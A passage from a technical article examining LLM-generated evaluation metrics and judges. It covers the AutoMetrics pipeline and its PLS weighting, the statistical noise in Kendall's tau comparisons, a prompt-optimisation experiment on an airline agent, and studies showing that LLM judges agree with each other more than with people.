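The intervals in the paper describe how much the results vary when a generator runs again on the same data. They don't cover the luck involved in which items ended up in the validation set, because that set stayed the same in all five runs. If a metric has no relation to the human ratings and there are no ties, the standard deviation of τ over n items is

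√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

Of the 72 travel plans, 37 were in the training set. If half of the remaining 35 were in the validation set, n is about 17 and a useless metric's score has a standard deviation of 0.18. Such a metric could easily score 0.2 by chance, and if it rated the plans consistently, it would get that score in every run, with a narrow interval. Code ranks first among the cheap methods on the travel agent's ratings, at 0.208 ± 0.027, but this could also be due to chance.

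The table-work results seem to rest on even fewer items. With GPT-4o mini, Examples scored exactly 0.600 in all five runs for ratings of the agent. For ratings of communication, Examples with Qwen3-32B and MIPROv2 with GPT-4o mini both scored 0.890 ± 0.125. Two methods with different judges would rarely match to three decimal places unless τ could take only a few values. With five items and no ties, for example, τ can change only in steps of 0.2. These rows have the highest correlations in both tables, so they strongly affect the averages while providing little evidence.

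This problem is less severe in the large datasets, such as HelpSteer2, so the advantage of Examples on chatbot ratings is much better supported than any ranking for travel plans or table work.

### Ten metrics against one

The comparison also treats the generators unequally. In each run, the cheap methods and the fine-tuned model produce ten metrics each, while Examples and MIPROv2 produce one each. The reported τ for a cheap method is presumably the average over its ten metrics, including those based on the least important criteria the model proposed. A developer would drop the weak metrics, so the table probably understates how well Single Criterion can do for someone with enough ratings to choose among them.

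Suppose the ten Single Criterion metrics for product descriptions had τ values of 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.40, 0.35, 0.35, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18. Their average would be 0.343, the figure in the EvalGen row. If the shop could identify the best three from its training votes, those three would average 0.45. With few votes, it would sometimes pick the wrong metrics, so the real gain would be smaller.

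AutoMetrics itself makes such a selection, which gives another way to compare the generators. With Qwen3-32B, the 25 runs behind the paper's main results produced 250 Single Criterion metrics, 125 DSPy rubrics, and 25 metrics each from Examples and MIPROv2. Ryan and colleagues report that the system selected 67 of the Single Criterion metrics (27%), 16 of the rubrics (13%), and 10 metrics each from Examples and MIPROv2 (40%). This comparison favors Examples and MIPROv2, however, because AutoMetrics selects metrics by how well they fit the training ratings, and those two generators had already used the same ratings to choose their prompts. Single Criterion and the rubrics had used only a few rated outputs.

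The rubrics' low rate is consistent with the comparison of generators. With Qwen3-32B, Single Criterion had a higher τ than the DSPy rubric in 25 of the 31 rows, so describing each score level usually didn't help. But with GPT-4o mini, the rubric had the higher τ in seven of 12 rows.

All these scores come from validation data, and Ryan and colleagues used them to choose which generators to include in AutoMetrics. Luck matters less with eight candidates than in a search over many prompts, but the comparison has no separate test set to measure how much luck helped the top generator in rows where the scores are close.

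### Newer judges

Both judges are old by late 2026, and using current models as judges may change the ranking as well as the agreement with human ratings. Better judges should help most of these methods, but not code, which runs without a judge. A stronger judge might need fewer examples to apply a rating scale, which would reduce the advantage of Examples on ratings such as verbosity.

A newer judge doesn't guarantee close agreement with people, though. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared two ways of using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini: scoring outputs with a rubric and choosing between outputs. For each task, it ranked the outputs by the model's judgments and by those of human annotators, and then correlated the two rankings. The average Spearman correlations were:

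| Judge | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.200 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.242 | 0.611 |

The smaller model agreed with people more in both cases. These figures aren't comparable with the τ values above, and noise in the human rankings may have lowered them. *JudgmentBench* also doesn't compare ways of generating a metric, so it can't show whether Examples or Single Criterion would work better with GPT-5.4. But the gap between the two columns suggests that the form of the judgment can matter more than the choice between these two models, and all eight of Ryan and colleagues' generators score one output at a time.

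*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* uses a design that would suit a new comparison. It gives three methods the same 20% of the physician-scored cases: fine-tuning the judge, putting five scored examples in its prompt, and optimising the prompt with GEPA. It splits the data by case, so answers about one patient can't appear in both the training and the test data. A repeat of Ryan and colleagues' experiment could add Single Criterion and level rubrics to these three methods, and use the training ratings to pick one metric from each method before testing any of them. Every generator would then be tested on a single metric, as Examples and MIPROv2 already were.

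## Combining several metrics into one score

The web shop doesn't have to settle on one generator. It can run several metrics on each description and combine their scores, which helps if the metrics make different mistakes. Suppose k standardised metrics each have a correlation of r with the human ratings and ρ with one another. The correlation between their average and the ratings is then

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

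If five metrics each correlate at 0.3 with human scores and at 0.4 with each other, their combined score correlates at about 0.42 with human scores. If they correlate at 0.9 with each other, the combined score reaches only 0.31, which is barely better than a single metric.

### The AutoMetrics pipeline

AutoMetrics builds such a combination from a task description and a set of human ratings:

1. It generates 17 candidates: ten Single Criterion judges, five level rubrics, one judge prompt with selected examples, and one prompt from MIPROv2. For each, it also writes a metric card, a short document that covers what the metric measures, when to use it and its known limitations.
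2. It adds the 48 existing metrics in its collection, called MetricBank, which have metric cards too.
3. It searches the cards for metrics that suit the task and keeps 30.
4. It runs those 30 on the training set and fits a regression that predicts the human ratings from their scores.
5. It keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, whether positive or negative, and fits the regression again.
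6. It drops any generated metric with a negative weight.
7. It writes a report with the weights, the correlation with human ratings and details of each metric.

In step 3, ColBERT, a neural search model, makes a first selection of metrics, and a language model then picks from it. Ryan and colleagues tested whether this search finds the five existing metrics that agree best with people on a task. With Qwen3-32B as the language model, the first five results contained 33% of them on average, and the first 20 contained 69%. A plain keyword search did worse over five results (22%) but better over 20 (79%), and AutoMetrics keeps a number of results closer to 20 than to five.

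The search hardly matters for a task like the web shop's. Without reference descriptions, only 19 of the existing metrics can run, so the pool has 36 candidates and keeping 30 discards just six. With few ratings, AutoMetrics skips the existing metrics. The cut-off is fewer than 80 training examples in the paper, but 100 rows or fewer in the package that Ryan and colleagues released. Under either cut-off, the shop would choose its five metrics from the 17 generated ones. If it used 56 of its votes for training, running all 17 on them would take 952 calls to the judge. Grading 3,000 new descriptions with the final five would take 15,000 calls.

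### Weights from partial least squares

Steps 4 and 5 use partial least squares (PLS) regression with a single component. AutoMetrics first standardises each metric, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above that metric's average. PLS then finds the weighted sum of the metrics with the largest covariance with the human ratings, among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1. *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* (Krämer and Sugiyama, 2010) shows that each weight is proportional to that metric's own covariance with the ratings.

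Suppose the shop has one metric for the call to action and another for the use of customer reviews, with covariances of 0.4 and 0.3. Dividing both by √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.6. A description that is one standard deviation above average for its call to action and half a standard deviation below average for its reviews scores

0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5

The last step multiplies this score by a constant to match the scale of the human ratings. The constant is always positive here, so it doesn't change the ranking or Kendall's τ.

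Each metric's weight depends only on its own covariance with the training ratings, so the second fit in step 5 leaves the surviving weights in the same proportions. The procedure amounts to choosing the five metrics that correlate most strongly with those ratings and weighting each by its correlation. These correlations are often similar. In Ryan and colleagues' travel-planning example, the five weights range from 0.162 to 0.196, so a plain average of the five metrics would rank the plans in almost the same order.

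### Why not ordinary regression?

Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a weighted sum, gives unstable coefficients when metrics are strongly correlated. If the two metrics in the example had a correlation of 0.9, least squares would give them coefficients of 0.68 and −0.32. The shop would then penalise descriptions for good use of reviews, even though people preferred descriptions that scored well on it. If another sample of votes gave covariances of 0.35 for both metrics, the coefficients would change to 0.18 each, while the PLS weights would only move from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.71 each.

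This problem is worse when there are many metrics and few ratings. With 30 metrics and the 37 travel plans in the training set, ordinary regression would explain about 83% of the variation in the ratings (30/36) even if every metric were random noise. When there are more metrics than ratings, ordinary regression has no unique solution. PLS still works because it estimates each metric's covariance with the ratings separately.

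The drawback of this simplicity is that one-component PLS gives full weight to each of two metrics that measure the same thing, whereas ordinary regression can split the weight between them. Of the five travel metrics, the two that overlap on local culture together receive 43% of the total weight.

PLS can also overfit more than its single component suggests. Statisticians measure a model's flexibility in degrees of freedom, which here means how strongly the predictions respond to changes in the ratings. One component and an intercept would seem to make two. Krämer and Sugiyama prove a higher minimum for p standardised predictors:

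degrees of freedom ≥ 1 + p/λ

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the predictors' correlation matrix, which grows as the predictors become more alike, and the bound holds if λ is at most p/2. For 30 metrics whose pairwise correlations are all 0.3, λ is 9.7 and the minimum is 4.1. If the correlations are only 0.1, λ is 3.9 and the minimum is 8.7, which is a lot for 37 ratings. A more varied pool of metrics can make better combinations, but it also gives PLS more ways to fit noise.

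Castelli, Gannaz and Marteau (2023) reach a related conclusion in *A non-asymptotic analysis of the single component PLS regression*. In their bound on the prediction error, the part due to noise grows with the predictors' total variance relative to the variance along the direction that PLS picks. Useless metrics increase the total variance but add little along that direction. When the chosen direction carries too little signal, their version of the method sets every coefficient to zero. AutoMetrics still returns a metric, but its report includes a warning if the correlation with human ratings isn't statistically significant. The warning is reliable only if the significance test uses ratings that weren't used to choose the metrics.

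### MetaMetrics

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024) fitted combinations of metrics to human ratings before AutoMetrics did. In *MetaMetrics*, they combined only existing metrics, in two ways. One uses Bayesian optimisation to search for the weights that maximise agreement with people, measured for example by Kendall's τ. The other uses XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees and so can learn rules that a weighted sum can't express. To save computation, they also tried repeatedly removing the least important metric and refitting, then keeping the best version.

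They had far more human ratings than the web shop. On SummEval, they trained on 30% of the data, or about 480 summaries, and for translation they used three years of ratings from an annual competition. These are average τ values on SummEval:

| Method | τ |
|---|---|
| Plain average of metrics such as BLEU | 0.151 |
| XGBoost on the same metrics | 0.210 |
| UniEval | 0.362 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.422 |
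| Best combination that includes UniEval and G-Eval | 0.447 |

Fitting helped the older metrics, but not enough to make up for the lack of a good metric. G-Eval alone accounted for most of the final 0.447.

Learned weights don't always beat simple ones. For translation with references, Winata and colleagues report 0.827 for a simple weighted average, 0.825 for XGBoost and 0.819 for Bayesian optimisation, although they write that their method outperforms all the baselines, including other combinations. On RewardBench, Bayesian optimisation did beat a plain average, with 93.5% accuracy against 92.5%.

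MetaMetrics therefore suits tasks that already have good metrics and hundreds of ratings. AutoMetrics is meant for tasks that have neither, so it writes its own metrics and fits a simpler model.

### Results on the five main tasks

Ryan and colleagues compared AutoMetrics with five baselines on test data. "Best existing metric" is the metric in the collection that did best on the validation set. The MetaMetrics baseline is XGBoost fitted to that project's metrics. The LLM judge receives the same question as the original human raters. All figures are Kendall's τ, averaged over five runs.

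| Method | Simplification | Chatbot helpfulness | Product descriptions | Code edits | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing metric | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.074 |
| MetaMetrics | 0.127 | 0.204 | −0.214 | 0.025 | −0.119 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.223 |
| LLM judge, GPT-4o mini | 0.272 | 0.259 | 0.161 | 0.069 | 0.199 |
| DnA-Eval, GPT-4o mini | 0.234 | 0.255 | 0.174 | 0.152 | 0.185 |
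| AutoMetrics, GPT-4o mini | 0.321 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.160 | −0.034 |
| LLM judge, Qwen3-32B | 0.294 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.025 | 0.276 |
| DnA-Eval, Qwen3-32B | 0.042 | 0.260 | 0.232 | 0.071 | 0.353 |
| AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.145 | 0.365 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics had the highest τ on all five tasks. But with GPT-4o mini, its τ on travel plans was −0.034, slightly worse than chance, while the plain judge reached 0.199. It also fell just short of the best existing metric on chatbot helpfulness. Ryan and colleagues' own table therefore contradicts their claim that AutoMetrics is the best option for every dataset and model.

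Weak candidates probably don't explain the failure on travel plans. When Ryan and colleagues compared the generators on validation data, Single Criterion, the DSPy rubric, Examples and MIPROv2 all averaged at least 0.45 on the same rating with GPT-4o mini. But only 35 plans were left for validation and testing combined, so the two sets could differ a lot by chance. AutoMetrics may also have picked the wrong five candidates because it had only 37 training plans.

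Most of AutoMetrics's leads with Qwen3-32B are small compared with the variation between runs. On simplification, it leads the judge by 0.022, with an uncertainty of about ±0.045 if the two errors are independent. On product descriptions, it leads by 0.110, with an uncertainty of ±0.14. Only the lead on code edits is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and it is just 0.007 over an existing metric. The more convincing evidence is that AutoMetrics was first or nearly first in nine of the ten comparisons, while the strongest baseline varied from one comparison to another.

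The paper's headline figure also doesn't match its table. Ryan and colleagues report that AutoMetrics improves on the LLM judge by 33.4% on product descriptions, but going from 0.272 to 0.382 is an increase of 40.4%, and rounding can't explain the difference. A gain of 33.4% would require a baseline of about 0.286, which perhaps came from an earlier run. The final conference version repeats both the percentage and the two values, and the package's web page repeats the percentage.

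A percentage increase in τ isn't very informative. The baseline judge answers only "good" or "bad". If it approves about half the descriptions, a τ-b of 0.272 means that it ranks about 64% of good–bad pairs correctly, counting a tie as half. AutoMetrics gives finer scores, so its τ-b of 0.382 corresponds to about 77% by the calculation used earlier for metrics without ties. This improvement would be useful to the shop if it held up on more than a few dozen descriptions.

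### Which parts of the pipeline help?

Ryan and colleagues also varied one part of the pipeline at a time, using Qwen3-32B and validation data. The first test changed which metrics AutoMetrics could choose from:

| Pool | Simplification | Chatbot helpfulness | Product descriptions | Code edits | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing metrics only | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.389 | 0.155 | 0.258 |
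| Generated metrics only | 0.276 | 0.308 | 0.503 | 0.132 | 0.433 |
| Both | 0.275 | 0.387 | 0.474 | 0.152 | 0.329 |

Adding existing metrics helped with chatbot replies, for which the collection includes several reward models, and with code edits. It made no difference on simplification, although that task also has purpose-built metrics. It lowered τ by 0.104 on travel plans and by 0.029 on product descriptions. Those two tasks have no purpose-built metrics and the smallest training sets, with 37 and 57 examples.

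Code edits are also an out-of-distribution task, but existing metrics helped there, and Ryan and colleagues had thousands of ratings for them. The amount of data may therefore matter more than whether somebody designed a metric for the task.

Metric cards improved the search on all five tasks compared with one-sentence descriptions. The gain was 0.095 on product descriptions and 0.050 on chatbot replies, but at most 0.010 on the other three. Retrieving more metrics usually helped too, but on travel plans τ fell from 0.385 with five retrieved metrics to 0.329 with 30, perhaps because the extra metrics mostly added noise for the regression to fit.

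The best number of final metrics varied by task. On product descriptions, agreement with human judges was 0.474 with five metrics and 0.353 with one. A single metric did slightly better than five on chatbot replies (0.393 against 0.387) and also did better on travel plans (0.356 against 0.329). Ryan and colleagues chose five as a compromise between agreement, cost and consistency between runs.

In the 25 runs behind the Qwen3-32B results, AutoMetrics selected 125 metrics, of which 103 were generated. Of the other 22, 20 were reward models. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a much smaller collection of a few reward models and similar metrics would be enough. But if the runs followed the default rule for small datasets, all 50 metrics for product descriptions and travel plans had to be generated. On the three larger tasks, where existing metrics could also be selected, 53 of the 75 metrics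 (71%) would then have been generated.

### Chance correlations and the number of labels

Adding a metric can hurt, even though the regression can give it no weight, because the regression has to estimate how useful each metric is from a limited number of ratings. Suppose 19 existing metrics have nothing to do with what people want from a travel plan, and their scores are independent of one another. With 37 ratings, the strongest chance correlation between any of these metrics and the ratings will typically be about 0.35, positive or negative, which could easily exceed the correlation of a useful metric. The figure drops to about 0.24 with 80 ratings and 0.08 with 640.

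Generated metrics are somewhat better protected, because a model wrote them for the task and a negative correlation is a sign that something is wrong. AutoMetrics drops generated metrics with negative weights but keeps existing metrics that have them, since a metric such as length can be a valid sign of poor concision. The rule is sometimes wrong, because a generated judge may have the scale backwards on a rating such as verbosity, and a negative weight would correct this.

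The regression also favours the judge with selected examples and the MIPROv2 judge, because their prompts already fit the training ratings. In the printed run for product descriptions, the judge with examples received 24% of the weight, the second-largest share. Yet when Ryan and colleagues tested each generator separately on the EvalGen data, Examples was the weakest. The shop could avoid this bias by fitting the weights to votes that neither judge had used, though it would then have fewer votes for each step.

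Ryan and colleagues tested how many ratings AutoMetrics needs by training it on 5 to 160 examples for simplification, and up to 640 for chatbot replies and code edits. Agreement on the test set levelled off at about 80 examples on all three tasks. With fewer, results varied widely from run to run. Generated metrics alone did better than the full pool with 10 or 20 code edits, but the full pool did better on every task once there were enough ratings.

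The levelling off at 80 examples isn't a general rule. The experiment left out product descriptions and travel plans because those datasets are too small, yet they are the most like a new project. The levelling off may also come from AutoMetrics, which can't use a thousand ratings to discover a subtler criterion or learn how criteria interact. The 80 examples are also all for training, while the shop has only 80 votes in total. After it set some aside for testing, its results would still depend heavily on luck.

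### Optimising an airline agent

A metric that agrees with people can also be a target for improving the system it grades. Ryan and colleagues tried this on the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers and software checks whether it handled them correctly. They split the 50 tasks evenly between training and testing.

The benchmark's own check labelled the agent's 200 training conversations. From these labels, AutoMetrics built a score out of three generated metrics:

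| Metric | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies membership benefits correctly | Level rubric | 0.080 |
| Transfers to a human agent when appropriate | Level rubric | 0.060 |
| Follows the airline's rules | Single Criterion | 0.057 |

GEPA then rewrote the agent's prompt to raise this score. In a separate run, it used the benchmark's check as the target instead. Both runs had a budget of about 2,000 attempts. These are the shares of test tasks that the agent completed, according to the benchmark's check, averaged over five trials:

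| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.60 |
| Optimised against the benchmark's check | 0.68 ± 0.11 |
| Optimised against the generated metric | 0.72 ± 0.06 |

The final test measures whether the agent completed the task, so the agent couldn't do well merely by exploiting flaws in the generated metric. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a generated metric can match or exceed a verifiable reward.

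With 25 test tasks, each task is worth four percentage points, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.68 is one task and the difference between 0.72 and 0.60 is three. Ryan and colleagues report the three-task difference as statistically significant, but their five trials repeat the same 25 tasks, so the intervals don't account for chance in which tasks were in the test set. Even if the optimised agent had solved three extra tasks in a single trial and lost none, a standard sign test would give a p-value of 0.25.

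A bigger limitation is that the training labels came from the same check that the generated metric was supposed to replace, and that check also determined the final result. Human ratings of conversations would be noisier, and people might reward politeness or speed as well as correct bookings. The experiment therefore shows that AutoMetrics can turn an objective reward into a usable target, but it doesn't show that thumbs-up votes would work as well.

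It is also unclear how much the quality of the metric mattered. Its τ with the true reward was only 0.247, yet the agent improved at least as much as it did with the reward itself, possibly because an LLM judge explains its scores, which gives GEPA more information than a pass or fail. GEPA might also have improved the agent with almost any sensible feedback, which could be tested by running it with a one-line judge as the target. An experiment closer to the shop's situation would build the metric from people's ratings, optimise the agent against it, and have people who didn't give those ratings compare the old and new agents without knowing which is which.

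## When judges agree with each other but not with people

Most of the tests of a metric described so far need human ratings, and the web shop has only 80. It also has thousands of unrated descriptions, which any number of LLM judges could score. If judges from five companies all approve a description, the shop seems to have a trustworthy verdict without needing a person to grade it.

That would be sound if the judges made independent errors. Suppose each judge's pass/fail verdict is right 80% of the time. Two such judges agree on 68% of descriptions (0.8² + 0.2²), and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68).

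But language models learn from much of the same text, and developers tune them in similar ways, so several judges may all reward a confident tone or neat formatting. Suppose each judge's score is

score = aQ + bS + noise

where Q is quality as people see it, S is an unrelated cue such as a confident tone, and the noise differs from judge to judge. If all the scores are standardised, two judges correlate at a² + b², but each correlates with people at only a. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.7, that is 0.65 between judges and 0.4 with people. Averaging more judges cancels the noise but not S, so even an unlimited panel would reach only 0.4 / √0.65, or about 0.50.

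*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) reports this kind of agreement among judges that wrote sophisticated critiques but based their scores on shared surface features. Adding expert knowledge to the rubrics raised agreement by 22% in education and 27% in academic work, but lowered it in subjective domains. Song and colleagues think the lower agreement reflects real differences of opinion, in which case a rubric can improve while agreement falls.

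### Measuring the gap as an angle

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared agreement among judges with agreement among people. Their main dataset has 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

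| Rubric | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

The task-quality rubric covers constraints that a rater can verify. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two rubrics as subjective. On those two, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The first column alone does not show this problem.

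They also express each correlation as an angle. Subtracting a rater's average from each of their scores gives a list of numbers that can be represented as an arrow with one dimension per answer. Two arrows point the same way (0°) if the raters' scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and are at right angles (90°) if the scores are uncorrelated. The angle is θ = arccos |r|, where r is the Pearson correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 60°. For two raters, the angle contains no more information than r, but it makes it easier to picture a group of judges that all point in roughly the same wrong direction.

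An average of several people's ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it is easier to match. Comparing each judge with the average of all three people would raise the task-quality correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, and judges would then seem to agree with people more than two people agree with each other (0.474). To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues hold out one person, then compare both that person and the judge with the average of the other two.

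| Rubric | One judge | Held-out person | Five judges averaged | Estimated limit for more judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 56.4° | 51.2° | 50.0° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 64.4° | 67.6° | 66.5° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 63.8° | 65.5° | 64.6° |

On task quality, the average of two judges' scores (55.5°) is closer to the other people's scores than the held-out person's are. On linguistic acceptability, five judges together do worse than one person, and the estimate suggests that adding more judges like these wouldn't close the gap. The evidence is weaker for hallucinations, because the estimated limit is less than a degree from the human figure and is extrapolated from only five judges.

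On a second dataset, of medical advice, 14 judges chose between pairs of answers. Cohen's κ was 0.445 between judges but 0.128 between judges and people. The gap looks worse here, but noisy labels could account for part of it. The dataset merges its annotators' labels into one set, so nobody can tell how much the people agreed with one another.

The contrast between verifiable and subjective rubrics is also based on only one verifiable rubric. The difference between judge–judge and judge–human correlations varied by language too, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

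### Shared errors and a shared offset

Judges can also agree with each other because they all score too low. Such judges can rank every text correctly and still never give the same score as a human, as in the earlier example of a prompt that made every score four points too low.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measures this offset, the average difference between a judge's scores and the human scores. The table gives the average weighted κ for four judges: the decision model Jev, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An offset lowers weighted κ. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the other human raters.

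| Texts | Judge–judge | Judge–human | Human–human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
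| Chatbot replies (USR, PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed more with one another than with people on all seven sets of texts. Even so, on four of the six sets with a human comparison, they matched the human labels more closely than one rater matched the others. The labels are slightly easier to match, though, because they average one more rating than the scores each rater was compared with.

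All four judges scored lower than people on average on six of the seven sets, and the offset was largest on the essays, where they hardly ever gave a 4 or 5. If a course used these judges and admitted everyone with a score of at least 4, it would turn away most of the students whom the human raters would have admitted. Rank correlation can't reveal this problem, and neither can agreement among the judges, because they all share the offset.

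A few human labels are enough to correct a constant offset, for example by lowering the cut-off. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) adjusts the whole distribution of scores after the judge has finished. With GPT-4o mini, this also made the scores less sensitive to the wording and order of the rubric. The size of an offset can depend on small choices such as how labels are rounded. Nearly half of the essay labels are averages that fall halfway between two levels. The Decider's scores are 0.46 levels too low on average when these labels are rounded up, but the offset disappears when they are rounded down.

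The judges also share errors on particular texts, which changing the cut-off can't fix. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests three general-purpose judges on Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets. They repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these may not really be errors, since people disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors where the text had several human raters. Even so, a second judge adds little as a check if it nearly always repeats the first one's answer.

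### Do judges follow the rubric?

If judges rely on shared habits, changing the rubric may not change their verdicts much. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, first tested how well they could predict a judge's verdicts from the rubric alone. They trained a small classifier on HealthBench criteria and the judge's yes/no verdicts, without showing it the answers under review. On criteria it had not seen in training, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" verdicts) was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

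Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria alone, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Nearly every product description names the product, for example, but few mention the warranty period. These differences in difficulty could explain the entire result.

Two further experiments avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time. In the first, a language model wrote one answer to meet a criterion and another to violate it. In the second, the answer stayed the same and the model reversed the criterion. The researchers checked the pairs by hand. In both experiments, a judge that follows the rubric should change its verdict.

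| What changed | Pairs | Verdict changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 493 | 37.7% |
| The criterion, for answers by Gemma | 1,000 | 16.8% |
| The criterion, for answers by Llama | 1,000 | 32.2% |

When the answer changed, the judge changed its verdict in the expected direction in 37.7% of pairs, kept the same verdict in 44%, and changed it in the wrong direction in 18%. A judge that flipped a coin would change its verdict in the expected direction 25% of the time, so this judge did only modestly better than chance.

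The results for reversed criteria are harder to interpret. For Gemma's answers, the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite as unmet in 82% of pairs. This can be correct, because a reply that never mentions seeing a doctor fails both "advises the user to see a doctor" and "advises the user not to see a doctor".

The judge was also Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The closest test with newer models is in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026). They kept the descriptions of the score levels but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then converted each new score s back with 6 − s and checked whether it matched the judge's original score.

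A mismatch doesn't prove that the numbers influenced the judge, because judges sometimes give different scores to the same text. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran the original rubric twice. These are some of the results for summaries from SummEval:

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score after reversal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
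| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

The repeated run shows that reversing the scale affected Gemma 4 about four times as much as it affected GPT-5.4. Without that run, the models would look equally reliable. The two other current judges in the table mostly followed the descriptions, but GPT-5.4 had a difference of 16 points on MT-Bench, which uses a scale from 1 to 10.

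Averaging the original and converted scores raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually by 0.02 or less in Kendall's τ. This experiment changes only the numbers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would notice a reversed criterion. Repeating Bagaria and colleagues' second experiment with a current judge would test that directly, provided it used only criteria that can't be false at the same time as their opposites.

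Current judges can still misapply a negated criterion. A reply meets one HealthBench criterion only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check for *Agreement Without Alignment*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of requests for more information. Haiku correctly explained that the reply failed the criterion, but then marked the criterion as met.

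Judges also fill gaps in a rubric. Suppose description A is more accurate and has the right length, B has a better call to action, and the rubric doesn't say which matters most. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests judges on conflicts like this, where the rubric doesn't determine a winner. Six open models chose one anyway in 9% to 81% of cases. Every such choice that stayed the same when the answers swapped places favored the answer that won on more criteria, although the instructions had ruled out deciding that way. Even GPT-6.1 Sol chose a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of cases.

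If several judges all count criteria, they will agree on A, though the shop may care most about the call to action. A person may also happen to prefer A, so agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge followed the rubric.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Disagreement between judges might at least show which parts of a rubric are unclear. *Agreement Without Alignment*, published in October 2026, tests a way to repair rubrics on this basis without any human labels:

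1. A language model splits the rubric for each quality, such as coherence, into separate clauses.
2. Five judges mark each clause as passed, failed or not applicable for a sample of texts.
3. The software picks the clauses on which the judges disagree most, up to five and no more than half of the clauses for each quality.
4. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrites each of these clauses after seeing the disputed texts and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the software adds examples that all five judges passed or all five failed.

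The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored new texts with the original rubric, the repaired rubric, and a control rubric in which Opus had rewritten the same number of other clauses in the same way. The control was needed because longer clauses with examples could by themselves explain any improvement. The researchers set their hypotheses and tests before collecting these scores.

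The next table shows how the repaired rubric changed agreement, with 95% intervals in brackets. Krippendorff's α measures agreement between judges. Kendall's τ measures agreement with people for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's ρ for USR. Macro F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight.

| Dataset | Between judges, compared with original | Between judges, compared with control | With people, compared with original |
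|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | 0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | 0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | 0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | 0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | 0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the repair made the judges agree more with each other, and the control shows that this depended on which clauses Opus rewrote. But the judges came no closer to the experts, though the interval allows a gain of about 0.02 in τ.

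Neither of the other datasets showed a reliable effect. Agreement between judges rose on USR, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set as a meaningful change. The drop in agreement with humans on HealthBench wasn't significant after they corrected for running nine tests. HealthBench was also a weak test of the method, because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items and none came with examples.

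These are the levels of agreement with people:

| Dataset | Measure | Original | Repaired | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
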